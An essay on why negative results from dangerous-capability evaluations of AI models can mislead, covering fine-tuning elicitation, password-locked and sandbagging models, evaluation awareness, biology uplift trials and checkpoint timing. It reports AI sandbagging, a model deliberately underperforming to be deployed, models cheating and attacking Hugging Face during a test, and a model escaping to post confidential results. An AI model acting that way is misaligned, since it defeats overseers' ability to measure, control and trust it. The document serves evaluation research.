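An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering with the model restored nearly all of it. Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering, even with at most 128 examples and 16 parameter updates. TAR resisted tampering much better than the other methods, but it also wrecked the model's ability to hold a conversation.

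Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can stand in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They tested 65 unlearned models, counting versions saved at different points in the unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Compared with a private attack developed by AISI, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60.

This makes fine-tuning a useful cautious estimate, but not an upper bound. For five of the 65 models, the estimate was lower than the result of AISI's attack, and on the original model the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by four points. All 65 models came from one small Llama model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

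### Revealing a capability or teaching it

The fine-tuning used biology papers, though, so it may have taught the models the material again. It seems unlikely that 128 examples could teach that much, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. It would help to give the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge and see whether its scores rise as much.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and for some they first filtered out documents about the sort of biology that WMDP-Bio covers. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

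The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. (Representation rerouting in the table above is a form of circuit breaking.) The same text made no difference to the filtered models. If Wikipedia had taught the models biology relevant to weapons, the filtered models should have improved too, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

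The filtered models also resisted a much heavier attack, 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Some of the models Che and colleagues tested recovered most of their knowledge after 16 updates. Very fast recovery therefore suggests that the model had the capability all along, while recovery that takes many updates and a lot of data suggests that the training is teaching it.

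Resistance to 300 million tokens doesn't show that teaching the models is impossible. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the 550 billion tokens in their original training, and someone with more money could continue. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer in it. A closed-book test would therefore underestimate what such a model could do with a search tool. (The researchers note that in that case a person could use the search tool too, so the model may not be adding much.)

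The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and did the same with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and had been trained on the full amount of that data. The two models then did about equally well on biology, so a developer would have been wrong to cite the filtering as a reason to expect gpt-oss to know little biology.

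Training a model before testing it can reveal a capability it already had or teach it a new one. The difference does not matter if anyone can download the model's parameters, because users could do the same training themselves. But if only the company can train the model, a score that rose because of teaching overstates what the company's customers could do.

### Planting a capability and looking for it

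Nobody knows what perfect elicitation would find in a real model, so nobody can tell how close a given method came. Researchers get around this by hiding a known capability in a model and testing whether elicitation methods can recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard way to decide whether a model has a capability it does not show. The model counts as having the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French dictionary.

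Researchers trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The model's score with the password measured how much ability there was to recover. They then tried to recover that ability without the password on four kinds of task: writing code, criticising code, solving mathematics problems and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

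For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. It took a few hundred demonstrations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where each answer is a single letter. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a whole worked answer contains much more information than a letter.

But the demonstrations had to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities.

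This could become a serious problem as models improve. If a model is better than any person at some task, nobody can write the demonstration that would bring out its full ability. Evaluators may still be able to recognise a good answer when they see one. In that case they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one so weak that it rarely solved anything, which left very little to reward. (Prompt optimisation has the same trouble when every practice task fails.)

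A capability that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to find than one that is hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock to models that could already do the tasks, and behavior added late in training tends to be shallow. To check this, they trained some very small models with the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number.

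### Five models and a team of auditors

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify a sandbagging model without knowing in advance that it was sandbagging. A red team at AISI prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

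Two of the models were sandbaggers, both made from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

- Cedar imitated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a wide range of tests unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its "password" was the width of the indentation in the description of its tools.

The other three were honest, but the red team had tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab used far too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic halfway through its reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it appear to use more parameters than it did.

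The blue team spent up to 160 hours of work on the first round, in which it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared itself confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules of the game rewarded that.)

Reading the transcripts hadn't helped, because Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. One question was how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password, Cedar counted correctly and answered 11. Without it, Cedar numbered the items, including the chairs, even though it had just written that they should be ignored, and answered 8. The small Llama model made a similar mistake and answered 6. In an earlier practice game, the red team had instead produced its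 sandbaggers by telling a model to do badly and training on the results. One of them made such blatant mistakes that the blue team caught it from the transcripts.

Prompting gave misleading results. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, along with worked examples, and looked for a suspicious jump in the score, but Cedar improved less than Yew did. The team had also expected an irrelevant prompt, such as a Bible verse, to help only a model that was hiding something, yet honest models sometimes did better after one.

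The blue team had a better clue from probes it had built, but didn't trust it. Probes are simple classifiers meant to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's internal activations. They gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak.

In a second round, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It ran out of time for Yew but trained the other four on single correct answers, usually to questions from the test at issue. Cedar's scores rose above those it had achieved with the password, and the team correctly reversed its verdict on Cedar. But the team still got only two of the five models right. It had correctly suspected Oak in the first round but now cleared it. The team hadn't had time to fine-tune on hacking tasks, and training Oak on other subjects didn't change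 its hacking score.

After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. We can't tell from the experiment whether Oak would have learned something new from the demonstration or the password hadn't brought out everything Oak could already do.

Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% on noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

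So fine-tuning was good at removing the underperformance but bad at proving that there had been any. This limitation is mostly acceptable to someone who only wants to avoid a false negative, because she needs the higher score whatever the reason for the low one. It is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developers.

Taylor and colleagues also tried the training that developers use to make helpful-only models. The refusal rate fell to almost zero, but none of the models did better on the tests, and most scores got worse. Other researchers had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training material that was closer to the tests. A helpful-only model may therefore still be sandbagging.

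Real auditors might do better, because the rules of the game banned the blue team from working out which models the red team had started with. A developer would know that Cedar had 70 billion parameters, and might wonder why it performed like a model with 8 billion. But that reasoning can also mislead. The blue team suspected Yew partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. With only five models and one team of auditors, the game doesn't give a reliable detection rate.

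### How far can fine-tuning push a real model?

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst that someone could do with it after release. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and perhaps a few million dollars for computing, but who could not have built a similar model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker and used OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained the model with a web browser and a collection of specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

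The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because of the browser and the removal of refusals. But on OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat the helpful-only version of o3 just once, by one point, and it remained well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking scores barely changed, and the small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay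 unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI released the model.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been. A company that wants to release a model has some incentive not to find a reason against it, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways their work might have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A better scaffold might also fix some of the hacking failures, many of which came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up on a promising approach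 too soon.

They also compared gpt-oss with other models that anyone can download and found it at most slightly ahead in biology. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

A more general difficulty with fine-tuning is choosing what to train on. If the evaluator trains the model on the test task itself, the training may teach it the skill. If she trains it on something else, a model that sandbags only on the test task may keep sandbagging, as Oak did. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who picks five at random for training and keeps the other five for testing. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it.

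Human demonstrations can also teach a model the wrong approach. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so an agent that copied how people work might do worse than one that found its own approach. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models can be deliberately trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on examples quickly brought the hidden abilities back.

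### Instructed, trained in or spontaneous

Models can underperform when someone tells them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with older research on ape language, describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. Taylor and colleagues credit van der Weij and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that models can lower their performance to roughly that of a weaker system.

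The most worrying case would be a dishonest developer hiding a model's capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. But a model that has been told to fail may be easy to detect. Models normally do better on easy problems than on hard ones, and Redwood Research cites van der Weij and colleagues' finding that a model underperforming on purpose can be detected when it breaks this pattern. Cedar avoided this problem by copying a real model's mistakes.

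Cedar and Oak show that training can also make a model underperform, and that the underperformance can be hard to detect. They don't show how common this is, because the red team deliberately trained them to underperform. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer could cause underperformance by accident. For example, training that penalised open refusals might teach a model to give bad answers without saying so.

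*Lessons from a Chimp* describes another experiment that falls between instructed and spontaneous underperformance, because the prompt gave the model a goal and a reason to underperform without instructing it to fail. Researchers told the model that its goal was to advance mathematics and that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It did worse than it did without the statement about deployment, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

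There is much less evidence of spontaneous underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite one natural example, a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This is a real gap between what a model can do and what it does, but it doesn't require any strategy. A model might just be continuing the sort of conversation that appeared in its training data.

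None of these experiments found a model deciding, without any prompting, to fail a dangerous-capability test. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most of them weren't designed to detect it, and a model that did it as smoothly as Cedar would leave few signs. Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they gave no strong assurance of this. Cedar's sandbagging was built in, whereas a model that had to work out for itself when to fail, and how badly, might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning.

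### When the model recognises the test

A model that holds back only on tests has to be able to tell when it is being tested. Anthropic discusses this ability, called evaluation awareness, in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (September 2026), the company found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers realise, and admits that its methods of measuring this behaviour are imperfect.

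Anthropic says a model might then sandbag out of reluctance to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Kumari says models could sandbag on their own or because a person told them to. Anthropic does not report having seen a model do this on a dangerous-capability test.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily score lower. Kumari contrasts Anthropic's concern with the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation. Those models became so focused on the evaluation that they tried to obtain its solutions, though OpenAI didn't explicitly conclude that they knew it was a test. Unnoticed cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable.

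Anthropic is trying to make its evaluations more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real work inside the company. This should help with tests of propensity, since a test of whether a model sabotages ordinary programming work can look like ordinary programming work. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to make realistic, because few real users ask a model to break into an isolated computer and find a secret piece of text. Anthropic also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

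Even a small chance of sandbagging makes a negative result noticeably weaker. An evaluator might think a model is 50% likely to have a capability and have a test that catches 90% of capable models. If the model failed, she would normally lower her estimate to 9%. But if one in five capable models would recognise the test and fail it on purpose, the test would catch only 72% of them, and a failure would lower her estimate only to 22%. Giving the model more attempts wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix a bad prompt.

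The one-in-five figure is made up, and nobody knows the real one. The real figure may rise as models get better at recognising tests and at making convincing mistakes. If the most capable models were also the most likely to hold back, a strong capability might no longer be easier to detect in tests than a slight one.

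## Does failure on a test task rule out real-world danger?

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with all these problems, and the model still fails despite full effort, a good prompt and plenty of tokens. It has only failed a proxy task. Evaluators can't let people try to release a deadly virus to find out whether a model helps them, so they use quiz questions, written plans, isolated computers and harmless viruses instead.

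Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, state when failing the proxy rules out danger: success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If D means "can do the dangerous task" and P means "can do the proxy task", the evaluator needs:

D ⇒ P, from which it follows that not P ⇒ not D

The second step is always valid, but the first is false if a model could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy.

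### Another route to the same harm

A model that fails a test of whether it can teach complete beginners to do laboratory work could still help a trained biologist make a biological weapon. The biologist doesn't need those lessons. He may only need help with planning, or with working out why an experiment failed, and the model could be good at both.

Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company had accidentally given some models in training impossible tasks, according to a timeline described in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to hack anything. An evaluator who looked only at whether they completed the assigned tasks would have learned nothing about how good they were at breaking into computers.

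As with elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about justifying a proxy task for human misuse than for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a route that no human would think of. Even for misuse, evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do.

Whether a model must pass a test task to be dangerous also depends on who uses it. CSIS compares an actor's skills, money and equipment to a ladder, to which AI can add missing rungs. A state or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, so a model that is useless to a novice might add the last one that the state or expert needs.

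### Easy tests and hard tests

Failing a test is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the test is easy. If a model can't answer basic questions about how viruses reproduce, it surely can't guide someone through making one. Companies could use this sort of argument until recently. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial says that risks used to be easier to rule out because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the same test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

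These tests no longer provide reassurance, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since answering questions about experiments is different from getting them to work.

There is a good argument for making the tests much harder. Whenever a model passes a test, sceptics can say the test was too easy, and developers can move on to a slightly harder one. Even if models eventually pass all of these tests, decision-makers may still think the evidence too weak to justify delaying a release. It would be better to agree in advance on a test that would justify costly measures if a model passed it. For instance, researchers could give non-experts some money, a basic laboratory and several months, and see whether AI helps them make a harmless virus from start to finish.

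A harder test makes failure less reassuring. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has an even chance of getting through each. He will finish about 3% of the time. If a model's help guaranteed that he got through two of the stages, he would finish 12.5% of the time. That is four times as often, but he would still fail seven times out of eight. An evaluator who watched five novices work with the model would have about an even chance of seeing all of them fail.

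The evaluator can avoid some of this problem by recording how far people get, and by comparing them with people who don't have the model. The difference between the two groups is the model's uplift. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label, because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.)

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

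The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

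The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

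Only 4 of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The success rate of novices with the models was 0.79 times that of novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with the models cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling them, so it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

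The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise to around 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

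Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

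After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five of the trial's tasks (the other two were measuring liquids accurately and measuring RNA). They estimated that language models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) So for these models and participants, the average effect per task is unlikely to be much more than a 2.6-fold increase in the chance of success. But because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

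A limit on how much a model helps with one task also doesn't limit how much it helps with a whole project to the same degree. If a model made each of five independent stages 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make finishing all five almost six times as likely. This illustrates how modest help could compound over a longer project, but it isn't a forecast, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32.

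The trial provides stronger evidence about how many assisted novices succeed than about the ratio between the two groups' success rates. Four of the 77 assisted novices succeeded, so the 95% interval for their success rate is about 1% to 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were a 12% success rate without models and 27% with them. The trial makes 27% very implausible, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is still inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

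### Bad advice or lack of skill?

The low success rate might mean that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. One piece of evidence for this is that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. If a lack of these skills was the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much more.

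Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, needed no laboratory skill.

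The success rate for the hands-on part of the task could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original analysis. In that analysis, 56 of the 77 participants with models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, only 33 participants used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, including the 12 who did.

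The 41% may be too optimistic for the other participants, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis weakens the case that hands-on skill is a fixed barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials could find more uplift.

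Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected less from better models. After learning the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the assisted group if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. They made this forecast before the reanalysis appeared, and it now looks a little low to me. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so there is no direct test of either view.

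### Trials without a laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, using models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

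*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group worked without the AI model being tested, a second had it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

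Gupta and colleagues could therefore distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although in other fields the model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's. A negative result for one kind of weapon may therefore not hold for another. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of any improvement in the revised plans could have come from the extra time, which would make the model look more helpful than it was.

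| Trial | What participants did | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Mid-2025 models from three companies | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours each | Several 2025 models | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans over one or two days | An unnamed model before its release | Confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons |

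The 4.16 estimate measures right answers and the 1.42 estimate measures completed laboratory tasks, so they don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. Still, the choice of proxy matters a lot. An evaluator might have called the models nearly useless to novices after running only the laboratory trial, but would have been alarmed after running only the computer-based one.

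### Are volunteers like attackers?

A randomised trial is probably still the best negative evidence available for a claim about what novices can do in a laboratory. Random assignment separates the model's effect from differences between the people, and participants have to do the work instead of describing it. The METR post calls such trials "first among equals" in a wider set of evidence. It puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions.

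The result changed some minds. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to a null result from a trial that could easily have missed a doubling.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper on a pilot study, argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of pursuing statistical power. The reanalysis of the transcripts shows how useful such detail can be. But a developer also has to know how large an effect the trial could have missed before it can claim that its model is below a capability threshold.

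The participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best from the models. But participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. More practice may help only if it teaches people to notice wrong answers.

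Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and someone planning an attack might be more motivated. But 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so poor attendance doesn't explain the low success rate. The time limit may matter more, because participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker could keep going for a year. Participants with models got further through almost every step, so extra time might have let more of them finish, though it would have helped the group without them too.

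The participants' job was easier than an attacker's in some ways. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into a complete project. But they couldn't ask another person for help. The METR post says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

The trial also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use information that a lone novice couldn't. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Testing how much a model helps such groups would mean recruiting teams of experts and deciding what counts as success on a novel design. According to the METR post, this would probably be much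 harder than running a trial with novices.

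## Does it matter when in a model's life it is tested?

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and by the time its results appeared in 2026, companies had released better ones. Most negative results have this problem to some degree, because a test measures one version of a model and developers keep changing their models.

Training a large model takes months, and the developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Staff often start using a model before the public can, and after release its users keep finding better ways to use it. This table shows what a test can contribute at each stage:

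| Stage | What a test measures | What it can miss | What the result can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | What a half-trained model can do, perhaps after a little fine-tuning so that it follows instructions | Skills that later training adds | Whether to continue training, and how securely to store the parameters |
| After post-training | What a nearly finished model can do | Gains in later checkpoints, and abilities that refusals hide | Whether staff may use the model, and with what controls |
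| Internal use | What the model does in real work | Uses that staff never try | Whether to withdraw the model or delay its release |
| With safeguards on | What ordinary customers could get from the model | What someone could do after getting past the safeguards | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |
| After release, parameters private | What the model can do with current tools | Better tools and methods that come later | Who has access, and what the developer blocks or monitors |
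| After release, parameters public | What users can do by changing the model | Changes that nobody has tried yet | Very little about that model, though other defences can adapt |

An early test can affect the most decisions, but it is also the weakest evidence about the model people will eventually use.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected partners to look for security holes in their own software. Before this release, AISI had tested a checkpoint on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a second simulated network focused on industrial equipment.

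AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Both checkpoints had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. AISI doesn't say whether it also kept the scaffold and prompts the same.

Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better at The Last Ones. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both had a true success rate of about 50%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

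Other tests strengthen the case that the newer version was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks. It finds that the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The benchmarks include AISI's simulated networks, so this evidence isn't fully independent of AISI's own results.

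Epoch AI treats AISI's newer checkpoint as the version the partners received. If that's right, AISI's April results came from a weaker model than the one already in use. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published scores came from the early checkpoint.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in the April tests, but a conclusion that it couldn't would have been wrong within weeks. AISI had given two reasons for caution at the time. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, and its performance was still rising when it ran out of tokens. A developer that relies on a negative result should therefore say which checkpoint it tested and, before releasing a later one, repeat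 at least the tests that the model came close to passing.

### Danger before release

Outside evaluators often test a model shortly before public release, but by then the company's staff may have been using it for months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that the public couldn't use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both.

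In one incident, a model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI withdrew the model and later put it back into internal use with better safeguards. The company seems to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, as well as a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

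A test just before public release would have come too late to prevent either incident. Testing earlier wouldn't remove the danger, though, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability. Developers have to decide how securely to isolate a model before they know how capable it is. The cautious approach is to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one, and probably more so, until tests suggest otherwise.

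The law does little to make developers test before internal use. Transformer reports that California's SB 53, the only one of three state AI safety laws that was in effect in July 2026, requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go privately to a state office. The law sets no minimum standard for their contents, so a company could file on time without having run a new capability test.

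### Short windows and interrupted tests

Some tests now take so long that a short period of access limits what evaluators can learn. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had tried to secure, with no deliberate way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break in, at a cost of $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

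An evaluator with one week could do only about four runs of that length in sequence. She could do more in parallel, but if the first batch revealed a fault in the set-up, she might not have time for a second. She also couldn't build such a network after receiving the model, so she would have to rely on tests she had prepared earlier for weaker models.

More testing time can change the conclusion. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did. *Path to Astra* announced this conclusion on 1 September 2026, before the model's release.

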